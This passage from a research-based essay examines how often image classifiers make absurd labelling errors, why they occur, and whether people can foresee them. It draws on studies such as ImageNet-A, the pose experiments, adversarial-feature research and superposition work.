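Peychev and colleagues call any error that the program cannot explain a "model failure" and regard it as particularly severe. When they ran the program on the 378 errors that the panel had sorted, it left 62 unexplained. Its sorting matched the panel's for 73.1 per cent of the rest.

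However, a model failure need not be absurd. The panel had classed 25 of those 62 errors as fine-grained. An error with a known explanation can also be radical. Peychev and colleagues mention networks that label an image "ox" when it shows only a green pasture. Most people would find that label ridiculous, but this type of error counts as explainable.

### Have the errors become milder?

Peychev and colleagues ran their program on 962 networks and found that model failures made up a smaller share of the errors in more accurate networks. For pictures of artefacts, this share fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed about 93 per cent, counting any object in the picture as a correct answer. Networks trained on more pictures also had a smaller share of model failures than equally accurate networks trained on fewer.

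This seems to contradict Bertinetto and colleagues, who found no such improvement. The difference may be partly because their networks were older, and partly because some labels are missing. Peychev and colleagues show a picture of an ox with a barn and a fence, which ImageNet labels only "ox". A network that answers "barn" is right, but its answer counts as a severe error under the tree because barns and oxen have little in common. Missing labels like these account for up to 60 per cent of a network's apparent errors, and the share grows as accuracy rises. They could keep the average severity high even as the real errors become milder.

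Vasudevan and colleagues also compared ViT-3B with Greedy Soups, a slightly more accurate network. Greedy Soups had a somewhat smaller share of major errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the two networks have nearly the same accuracy, comparing them is a weak test of a trend, and the result is only weak evidence against the larger comparison.

Shi and colleagues tested 75 models, including 39 that had learned from pictures paired with text. When these 39 were included in the comparison, the more accurate model no longer always made milder errors. Error severity on ordinary ImageNet pictures was also a better predictor than accuracy of how well a model would handle very different pictures, such as sketches.

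The flat trend of 2019 is therefore poor evidence about newer networks. Their errors have probably become milder on the whole, but the best evidence comes from a program that measures how explicable an error is rather than how absurd it is.

### A syringe labelled "hamster"

In one error shown by Vasudevan and colleagues, ViT-3B labelled a picture "hamster" when its ImageNet label was "syringe". In WordNet, a syringe is an instrument and a hamster is an animal, so their common ancestor is near the top of the tree and the severity is close to the maximum. Odd-one-out judgements would almost certainly put them far apart too, because few third objects would make people pair a syringe with a hamster.

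The panel saw a chinchilla in the picture. ImageNet has no label for chinchillas, and a hamster looks quite similar, so the panel put the error in the out-of-vocabulary category. A tree and a table of similarities both compare only labels, not the picture. Anyone who had only the two labels would call this error absurd, but it looks reasonable to a person who can see the animal.

Expert review therefore comes closest to the test that Rathkopf and Heinrichs set, which is whether the label "would strike humans as radically incorrect". It is still an imperfect match, because "obviously incorrect" is a lower bar than "radically incorrect". Anyone can see that "dog" is the wrong label for a clear photograph of a cat, but the two animals are similar. The panel's major errors may include many that are not radical. The panel also had only five members, who acknowledge that their verdicts reflect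 their own view of the world. A closer test would be to show a large number of ordinary people each picture with its wrong label and ask how absurd they find the label.

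## How often do such errors happen without an attacker?

On clear photographs, a strong classifier probably makes a few absurd errors per thousand pictures. This estimate rests on the expert panel's review of ViT-3B's mistakes on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues report that 155 of the mistakes were major, or obviously wrong, which is about eight per thousand pictures. An absurd label is obviously wrong to anyone who can see the picture, so nearly all the absurd errors should be among the 155.

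### Counting major errors

A panel of five reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes in two rounds. Nobody had judged 221 of them before, so in the first round every member rated all 221. When the members disagreed, they discussed the picture and then voted. Sometimes one member had found evidence that the others had missed. The panel removed 140 answers from the list of mistakes. In the second round, it went through the remaining 536 and rated the severity of the 378 that it still considered errors.

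Many of the major errors are not absurd. The errors most likely to be absurd are the 13.8 per cent of all errors that the panel blamed on spurious correlation, because they include labels unlike anything in the picture. That is about 52 errors, or one picture in 380. A few of these are easy to understand, such as the desk labelled "desktop computer", and the other categories may contain some absurd errors. The panel did not rate absurdity, so a rate of a few absurd errors per thousand pictures is only a rough guess.

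The share of major errors was similar on a second test set and for a second network. The panel checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, a newer test set that resembles the original. It confirmed 53 as errors and rated 41.5 per cent of those as major, compared with 40.7 per cent on the original set. Greedy Soups, the slightly more accurate network, made 249 errors on the original set. About 89 of these were major, which is one for every 225 pictures in the set.

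These rates are low even by human standards. On 1,000 pictures that human experts had also labelled, the best expert scored 97.4 per cent, ViT-3B 97.8 per cent and Greedy Soups 98.6 per cent. But ViT-3B made some errors that a person familiar with the labels would not make. Humphreys's Roger also combines high accuracy with occasional bizarre mistakes.

A more accurate network makes fewer errors, but some of them are new. Greedy Soups gave 198 apparently wrong answers that ViT-3B had not given, and the panel confirmed 106 of them as errors. Many networks also get some of the same pictures wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong networks made a major error. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet from 2012, got between 10 and 25 of them right. The best newer network, a version of CoCa, got 42 right.

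Both networks in the main count date from 2022. Later classifiers probably do better on the same pictures, since Peychev and colleagues found that severe errors make up a smaller share of the mistakes of more accurate networks. But ImageNet pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, which are easier to classify than many pictures in practical use, so the rate could be higher for pictures from a security camera or a moving car. Even at one error in 380 pictures, a service that labels a million pictures a day would make about 2,600 such errors daily.

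### How ImageNet-A was made

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, to test classifiers on harder pictures. It uses 200 of ImageNet's labels, but the photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where users post and identify wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two networks did most of the selecting, and people made the final choice. It is therefore misleading to describe ImageNet-A as a hand-picked subset of ImageNet, as people sometimes do.

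The work had five steps:

1. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 labels that were different enough for a confusion between them to count as egregious. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is such an error, while mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
2. They downloaded photographs that users had tagged with these labels.
3. They ran each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which looked at ten different crops of it. They discarded the photograph if a network labelled any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct label a confidence above 15 per cent.
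4. They limited each confusion to 15 photographs, because a few confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common.
5. They went through the shortlist by hand and kept good photographs that clearly showed only one of the classes.

For the label "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, the shortlist had 1,452, and they picked 80. They say some labels would have had no photographs left after the first round of filtering if they had started from ImageNet's own test pictures.

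Many of the resulting errors are radical. A network labelled a black and white dragonfly "skunk". Another dragonfly got the label "manhole cover" and a fox squirrel got "sea lion", each with 99 per cent confidence. According to Gizmodo, a network also labelled a dragonfly "banana", and the researchers suspected that a yellow shovel nearby was the cause. Other errors in the collection are mild, despite the choice of labels. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94 per cent confidence. The picture contained no pumpkin, but the mistake is easy to understand because people put candles in jack-o'-lanterns.

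People find the photographs in ImageNet-A much easier than classifiers do. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) puts human accuracy on them at about 90 per cent, so most of the classifiers' errors cannot be due to pictures that nobody could recognise, like the overexposed cube.

ImageNet-A cannot show how often such errors occur, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only failures. A network's score on the set would be the same whether they had searched ten thousand photographs or a hundred million to find the 7,500 in it. The dragonfly counts do not provide a rate either. The shortlist was 16 per cent of the photographs that passed the basic filter, but it left out pictures that the networks got wrong on only some crops, as well as surplus examples of common confusions. The final set contains 80 dragonfly photographs, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that they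 could have chosen hundreds more.

The limit of 15 photographs per confusion also removes examples of common confusions but not of rare ones, so a strange mistake such as "skunk" for a dragonfly makes up a larger share of ImageNet-A than of the networks' original errors.

### Rising scores on ImageNet-A

Ordinary classifiers correctly classify more than 90 per cent of normal ImageNet pictures with these 200 labels. The two networks that Hendrycks and colleagues used as filters would score zero on ImageNet-A, because the set contains only pictures that both got wrong. Other networks also scored very low, although the selection did not guarantee that they would.

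| Network | Description | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | An early convolutional network | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | The same design as the filters, trained from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | A deeper version of ResNet-50 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with extra training | First trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | A deep network with redesigned layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | A vision transformer | 28.2% |

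The networks thus share many weaknesses. *ImageNet-X* also concludes that models share similar types of failure, whatever their design and however much data they learned from. The study labels ImageNet pictures with factors such as pose, texture and whether something blocks the view. For each factor, it divides a model's error rate on the pictures with that factor by its overall error rate, so a ratio of 2 means that the model is wrong twice as often on those pictures as on average.

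Scores have since risen. Jia and colleagues tested several families of vision-language models, including CLIP. These models compare a picture with a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and return the label whose sentence fits best. "Robust" versions of CLIP, given extra training to resist small adversarial changes, classified 34.17 per cent of ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary CLIP did better, and a newer family called SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the tests. The study did not include the large commercial chat models of 2026.

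The rise shows that newer models can recognise many pictures that older ones could not. It is weaker evidence that absurd errors have become rarer, partly because calling a dragonfly a "skunk" lowers accuracy by the same amount as calling it a "grasshopper".

The photographs are also all ones that ResNet-50 got wrong. A newer model may have weaknesses that ResNet-50 did not have, and the collection contains no pictures chosen to reveal them. Vasudevan and colleagues warn that later models may easily reach very high scores on such a set. A fair test of a new model would require searching for that model's own failures or, better, reviewing every error it makes on a random sample of pictures.

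The robust models' low score suggests that training a model to resist tiny deliberate changes does not protect it against errors on unaltered photographs, and may make them more frequent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen a similar result with a ResNet-50 trained against small adversarial changes, which scored 1.68 per cent on ImageNet-A, slightly below the 2.17 per cent of an ordinary ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues also found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

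### Unusual poses and small shifts

A more controlled way to study accidental errors is to take an object that a network recognises and change only how it appears. Alcorn, Li and colleagues did this in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), using computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network that got 77.45 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. It got 83.23 per cent right when they showed it the objects in common poses against a plain background, so using artificial pictures did not in itself make it less accurate.

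They then rotated and positioned each object at random in front of the camera, without selecting poses to make the network fail. For the median object, the network now labelled only 3.09 per cent of the pictures correctly.

With a confidence above 70 per cent, the network gave the median object 240 different wrong labels, and it gave the 30 objects together 797. Far fewer than 240 ImageNet labels describe things that resemble a fire truck or a traffic light, so many of these errors must have been absurd. The network's median confidence was 21 per cent for wrong labels and 41 per cent for correct ones.

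The 97 per cent failure rate comes from random poses, including upside-down buses and objects so far away that they looked small, so it does not estimate how often a car's camera would mislabel a bus. Alcorn and colleagues say that people could recognise many of the misclassified objects, but do not claim that people could recognise all of them. They also call naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Still, such poses do occur, and the team found photographs of overturned vehicles on the internet that networks misclassified, then reproduced the errors with its own models.

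In another experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one thing at a time. For a typical object and starting pose, the smallest change they found that led to a wrong label was a rotation of about 8 degrees, a sideways shift of 2 pixels or a change in apparent size of 5.4 per cent. Few people would notice a shift of 2 pixels, and it has no bearing on what the object is. The experiment recorded only whether the label was still correct, so it cannot show how many of the new labels were absurd and how many were near misses, such as another kind of vehicle.

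Other researchers found the same sensitivity at about the same time. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a picture of a room. Moving the elephant slightly could change the answers of an object detector, a program that locates and labels things in a picture. Azulay and Weiss (2018) studied shifts of a few pixels and asked in their title why convolutional networks "generalize so poorly to small image transformations". In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed changes to these networks to make them less sensitive to shifts.

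Small changes like these can also occur naturally between video frames. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a video of a swimming American alligator in which a network's label jumped between unrelated classes from one frame to the next, although a person would see the same animal throughout. Networks labeled other pictures of the swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

The early pose errors also occurred in other networks. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90 per cent confidence and tested two other classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on them. For the median object, these networks misclassified more than 99 per cent of the pictures, but their wrong labels usually differed from Inception-v3's. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1 per cent of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7 per cent.

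Extra training helped mainly with the objects it included. After Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67 per cent to 6.7 per cent. It still misclassified 89.2 per cent of the poses of seven objects left out of the training.

### Sheep on empty hillsides

Absurd errors also occurred in commercial products. In 2018, Microsoft's Azure cloud platform included an image recognition service that wrote captions and tags for pictures. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, Shane (2018) gave it a picture of a green hillside, and it reported sheep. She enlarged the picture and inspected every speck, but there were none. The service made the same mistake on a second picture, where she knew that sheep had been nearby but out of view. Her blog, AI Weirdness (2018), adds that it reported sheep in every landscape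 of this type it processed.

Image recognition programs also failed to recognize real sheep in unexpected situations. Shane and people who answered her request on Twitter collected pictures in which programs labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep held by a person as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. Goats in trees were labelled as birds or giraffes. Most of the examples in the thread came from NeuralTalk2 rather than Microsoft's service.

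"Flower" is an absurd label for a sheep of any colour. Reporting sheep on an empty hillside is less clearly absurd, because a hillside is a sensible place to expect them and someone glancing at a distant slope might mistake white rocks for a flock. The service's error looks stranger than that mistake because the picture contained nothing a person would mistake for an animal.

The case also suggests that an accidental error can be frequent under particular conditions. If the service mislabelled nearly every treeless green hillside, a hiker sorting holiday photographs would learn little from its average error rate. But Shane chose her pictures to find mistakes, and her readers sent in funny ones. Her collection, like ImageNet-A, therefore shows that the errors exist but can't be used to estimate how common they were among all the pictures customers submitted.

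### Current vision-language models

Newer models can still misclassify many pictures with unusual content. For one test, Jia and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ten kinds of animal from descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A program started with 20 descriptions for each animal and recombined and altered their words over eight rounds, favouring descriptions whose pictures most often fooled a classifier. CLIP classified only 38.25 per cent of the final pictures correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten labels.

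The program searched for descriptions that would cause mistakes, so these errors are not accidental, and the score doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary pictures of dogs. The pictures are adversarial examples under Goodfellow's wider definition, although nobody edited the generator's output. Every label in this test was an animal, so the wrong answers may often have been mild, such as "cat" for a dog in a coat.

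Jia and colleagues also used photographs of 100 kinds of object with printed or handwritten words attached, such as a sticker naming something else. The robust versions of CLIP got only 31.6 per cent of these right. People had attached the words on purpose, but the same kind of error could happen by accident, because packaging, signs and T-shirts often carry the names of other things. Labelling a cardboard box "pizza" because the word is printed on it is a fairly understandable mistake, but labelling a van "pizza" for the same reason is harder to excuse.

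## Why does a network make them?

No single cause seems to explain every absurd error. Some explanations concern the list of labels, some the network's arithmetic, and others the patterns it learns from its training pictures. Researchers have tested most of these explanations on adversarial examples or other artificial pictures, so applying them to ordinary photographs takes some guesswork.

### Forced choice

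A classifier has to return one of its labels even for a picture that resembles nothing in its training data. A person who had to label a teapot as either "cube" or "hippopotamus" would also give a silly answer.

Forced choice explains why the network answers at all, but not why it is confident. With ten labels, softmax could give each a probability of 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues say a network should do this for a meaningless picture, but their noise experiment shows that networks don't. They gave the same noise to several kinds of digit classifier and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half.

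| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | none |

The network with a yes-or-no output for each digit could output "no" for all ten. It still classified 68 per cent of the noise pictures as digits, so having to choose a digit is at most part of the explanation.

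The traditional remedy is to add an extra output for pictures that belong to none of the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network that made no errors on plain noise and was just as accurate on real digits. But it still made errors when they altered the noise with one step of the gradient-sign method.

Forced choice also causes many mild errors, such as the chinchilla labelled "hamster", and it cannot explain why a classifier calls a cube a hippopotamus when "cube" is one of its labels.

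### Confidence far from the training pictures

Softmax regression computes each score as a weighted sum of the values in the picture. If all the values become five times as large, so do the differences between the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading label a probability of 0.67, but scores of 10, 5 and 0 give it 0.99. The classifier therefore becomes more confident as the picture moves further from anything it has trained on. An RBF network, by contrast, gives high scores only near points it has learned, which is why the noise did not fool it.

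Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave much like simple weighted sums because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

The same property explains why tiny adversarial changes work. If $w$ is the list of weights for a score, $x$ the picture and $\eta$ the change, the new score is

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ raises the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting it from every value with a negative one. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score then rises by $\epsilon m n$. For a picture with 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and the panda's $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the rise is 10.5, which is easily enough to put "hippopotamus" ahead of "cube". If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel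 out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this explanation by altering images of digits to fool a deep network and then giving them to simpler classifiers. When softmax regression, a linear classifier, was also wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. When an RBF network was also wrong, it did so only 54.3 per cent of the time. The deep network's errors therefore seem to be largely those of a linear classifier, though Goodfellow and colleagues say this doesn't account for all of them.

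The noise experiment used pictures that no camera could have produced, because about two thirds of their random values would fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a digit picture. A photograph of an overturned bus is unusual, but much less extreme. Linearity also doesn't predict which absurd label a network will give. One network classified 45.3 per cent of its false alarms as fives and none as eights, presumably because of the weights it learned.

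RBF networks are not a practical solution, because they handle ordinary variation in pictures poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar resistance but found them very hard to train.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

An absurd label may also come from a pattern that really does go with that label in the training pictures, but that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit such patterns. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it agrees with the correct label on average:

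$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can make it point to the wrong class. The shape of a cat's ears is probably robust, while a faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels may not be. Standard training rewards only correct answers, so the network learns to use both kinds of feature.

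The main experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify pictures:

1. Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, for example of a dog, and chose another label at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture very slightly until a standard network labelled it "cat".
3. They added the altered picture to a new training set under the label "cat", although people still saw a dog.
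4. After doing this for the whole collection, they trained a new network on the altered pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network with normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the new network got 87.9 per cent right, compared with 96.6 per cent after normal training.

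Visible features may have helped in this version, since the alterations can add faint traces of them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and would fail on ordinary pictures. Networks trained this way still got 43.7 per cent of ordinary pictures right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the reduced ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent respectively.

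These results are hard to explain unless the alterations contain real information about the classes. A network can therefore give an absurd label because it relies on a pattern that usually predicts the class correctly.

Other adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one particular network instead of a useful pattern. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs". To find them, they trained four more copies of the network they attacked, changing only the random starting weights. If an altered picture fooled the original network but hardly changed the copies' output, they attributed the error to a bug.

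When an attack could change each value by up to 3/255 of its range, 39.6 per cent of the successful examples had little or no effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did. So very small attacks often rely on bugs, while larger ones mostly use patterns that the copies have also learned.

Crawford and colleagues also deliberately made examples that did not fool the copies. A new network trained on these pictures with random labels scored 11.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. After a slight random rotation, crop or change of colour, the original network went back to the correct label in about 86 per cent of cases.

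All of this evidence comes from attacks. A clear photograph of a dragonfly might by chance contain a faint pattern that usually goes with skunks, but these experiments did not test for this.

### Texture, background and other shortcuts

Some misleading patterns are easy to see once somebody points them out. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, as "cat" in this example, while standard networks mostly classified them by texture, as "elephant".

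*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes such habits as shortcuts, rules that work on the usual test pictures but fail under other conditions. Relying on the snow behind the huskies is a shortcut, and Microsoft's service probably used another when it reported a green hillside as sheep. Ordinary training does little to discourage such rules. If nearly every sheep in the collection stands on grass, a network that responds to grass will rarely be penalized for it.

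Shortcuts are probably the best explanation of accidental errors, but it is easy to think of one after the fact. The yellow shovel near the dragonfly could plausibly explain the label "banana", though most photographs contain something that would seem to explain a wrong label. A simple check is to remove the shovel from the picture and see whether the label changes.

A network can also rely on a clue that nobody would suspect. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), Carter and colleagues hid more and more of a picture for as long as the network remained confident. On CIFAR-10, networks were still confident with 95 per cent of the pixels hidden, when people could no longer tell what the picture showed. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were often enough for a confident classification. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation.

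Overinterpretation shows that networks can respond to meaningless-looking fragments without an attacker, since the remaining pixels were unaltered. It does not show that a network relies on the border when the whole picture is available. The networks' labels in these tests were also mostly correct, so the study mainly concerns right answers with odd causes. Responding to borders in this way could plausibly cause an absurd error when a picture's border resembles one typical of another class, but the study does not show this.

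### Features that share neurons

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. On a common view, the network represents each feature as a direction in this space. Features do not affect each other if their directions are at right angles, but a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, computes scores for all 1,000 ImageNet labels from 512 numbers.

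Networks can fit in more features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The features then interfere. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose the direction for "hippopotamus" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 30 unrelated features. Each active feature then adds a little to the hippopotamus reading, and the sum of these additions is the interference. A picture of a cube that fully activates two of the features produces interference of 0.2, which is small enough to ignore. An attacker who activates all 30 at half strength produces interference of 1.5, although nothing in the picture looks like a hippopotamus.

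Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Increasing superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis found only indirect signs of the same effect in ResNet-18. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the weakness there.

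Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the directions of features in small artificial networks to calculate the best attack. They then ran a standard attack and compared its change to the input with the calculated one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Attacks made for one network also worked on another in up to 98 per cent of cases when the two had arranged their features alike, but in as few as 5 per cent when they had not. Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer had the structure they expected. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without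 it.

Interference is an attractive explanation of absurd errors because it connects unrelated features. It may also explain why such errors are rare. Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the total interference is usually small. An odd photograph could activate an unlucky combination by accident, but these experiments all used attacks, so they did not test this.

### Do networks order the classes differently?

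Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace strange errors to how a network ranks labels. A person's second-best answer for a hippopotamus might be "elephant". They suggest that a network may rank some classes so differently that its second-best answer for a cube is "hippopotamus", to which it assigns a high probability. If so, when the network gets a cube wrong, it gives the label it ranks next, even though people find that answer absurd.

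A network's strange ranking of labels can explain an absurd error only if the strangeness also appears for pictures that the network labels correctly. Any network that calls a cube a hippopotamus has ranked "hippopotamus" first for that picture, so pointing out the strange ranking there explains very little.

The evidence so far is against a generally strange ordering. The expert panel classed nearly two thirds of ViT-3B's errors as confusions between similar things. In the study by Ozbulak and colleagues, the network still labelled most altered pictures of dogs as some kind of canine, and the wrong labels had usually been among its top five for the original photograph. Networks seem to acquire a roughly human ordering even though the training penalty doesn't require one, probably because similar things tend to look alike. The results of Alcorn and colleagues also don't fit a fixed strange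 neighbour, since their network gave a typical rotated object 240 different wrong labels with high confidence.

But these findings are mostly averages, so a few classes could still have odd neighbours. To find out, researchers could collect many photographs of cubes that a network labels correctly and record the runner-up label and its probability for each. People could then judge how absurd each runner-up would be as an answer. Next, researchers could look for videos in which the network suddenly mislabels a cube, and check how the wrong label ranked in the frame before.

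Rathkopf and Heinrichs would be right about cubes if "hippopotamus" often came second with a fair probability and the network's errors on cubes tended to be "hippopotamus". They would be wrong if the usual runner-up was "box" and "hippopotamus" jumped from 400th place to first in a single frame. The cause would then more likely be something in that frame. The probabilities matter as much as the ranks, because when "cube" has a probability of 0.9999, all the other labels share 0.0001 and their order may mean little.

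Until someone does this, a difference in ordering seems better as a description of absurd errors than as an explanation of them.

### Buckner's theory of artefacts

If networks use patterns that people can't see, it matters whether those patterns exist in the world or are only products of the method. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner objects to sorting such patterns into just real signal and random noise. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which is a by-product of the method. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is useful for working out where the light came from, although the streak was not in the scene.

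A pattern that people cannot see may be real rather than an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. But an accurate prediction doesn't prove that a pattern is real, as the lens flare shows. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since flares that a film director adds deliberately are part of the picture.

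Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference:

- Researchers can classify the puzzling features and trace each type to a choice in the network's design. Early image generators, for example, left faint checkerboards in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step size of one operation and found ways to reduce them.
- They can apply different methods to the same data. A pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one.
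- They can intervene. If changing the feature also changes the thing under study in a predictable way, the feature is probably not an artefact.

The test for adversarial bugs by Crawford and colleagues is a limited version of the second idea. It can expose a quirk of one set of weights, but it could miss an artefact of the network's design, because the copies had the same design as the original.

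Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope that such a theory would let us anticipate strange errors. According to the HLRS blog post, this is impossible because it would require solving the problem of induction, the problem of justifying conclusions about new cases from past ones. Buckner discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's version of this problem. Every emerald found so far has been green, but this also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue afterwards. We therefore can't tell from the observations alone which pattern to expect in future.

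A network's training pictures fit many patterns, and the network learns some of them. According to the post, a theory of artefacts would have to predict which ones without running the network, and that would require a justified general principle of induction. The post adds that no one can make even approximate predictions.

This seems too strong, because researchers explained the checkerboards and knew which design choices to change without first solving Goodman's problem. All empirical science depends on induction, so if the unsolved problem ruled out a theory of artefacts, it would seem to rule out theories of lens flares too. It is also unclear why a theory shouldn't be allowed to use measurements from the trained network, as two of Buckner's three methods could.

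The objection is more convincing if we expect a theory to predict every future error. Adversarial bugs differ between networks with the same design and training pictures, so no theory could predict them from those alone. The post also claims that once we eliminate one strange error, another will appear, which fits the network that learned to reject plain noise but failed on altered noise. We could more realistically expect a theory of artefacts to identify the conditions that make absurd errors likely.

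### Causes of both accidental and induced errors

Forced choice, overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures and shortcuts can each cause an absurd error with or without an attacker. A classifier that has no label for teapots may be shown one by chance or on purpose. A photographer may choose an empty hillside to fool a program, as Shane did, or because they like the view.

Tiny changes add up to an error mostly when an attacker chooses them, because random changes of the same size nearly cancel out. Adversarial bugs probably also arise mostly from attacks, since a slight rotation or crop usually removes the error. The sensitivity to small shifts that Alcorn and colleagues found differs from a build-up of tiny changes, because a shift of 2 pixels, though small to the eye, can change values from nearly black to nearly white along every sharp edge in the picture.

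Non-robust features and interference could well cause both kinds of error. They are part of how a network handles every picture, including the ones it gets right, and work on overinterpretation shows that a network can give a confident answer that makes no sense to people from unaltered pixels alone. But the direct evidence that non-robust features and interference cause wrong labels comes from attacks, and it is still unclear how many absurd labels on clear, unaltered photographs they cause.

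## Can people foresee which absurd label a network will give?

Rathkopf and Heinrichs claim that, in practice, nobody can anticipate what strange errors will be like or how large they will be. If so, an engineer who knows that a network mislabels one picture in a hundred still cannot prepare for that error, and it would be hard to blame the engineer for failing to. The best-known evidence against the claim comes from experiments in which people did better than chance at guessing how a network would label adversarial pictures.

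Whether such guesses refute Rathkopf and Heinrichs's claim depends on what counts as foreseeing an error. A person might recognise the network's label among several options, name it from the picture alone, or pick out the pictures that the network will get wrong. Recognising the label is not enough to refute the claim, because somebody must already have run the network to obtain it. To foresee an error, people would have to pick out a picture that the network will get wrong and predict the label at least roughly, since the label determines how absurd the error is.

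### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names what pictures show and sometimes gives surprising answers. The participants then saw pictures that had caused such answers and guessed what the machine had answered. Most of the eight experiments had about 200 online volunteers.

The first experiment used 48 of the "fooling images" by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, abstract patterns that AlexNet had given labels such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Below each pattern, participants saw AlexNet's label and another drawn at random from those of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

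A random foil can be easy to reject. People may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are that colour. The second experiment therefore used the network's second choice as the foil ("pretzel" for the blob). In the third, participants chose from all 48 labels. In a variant of the third, participants answered the question "What is this?" with no mention of the machine.

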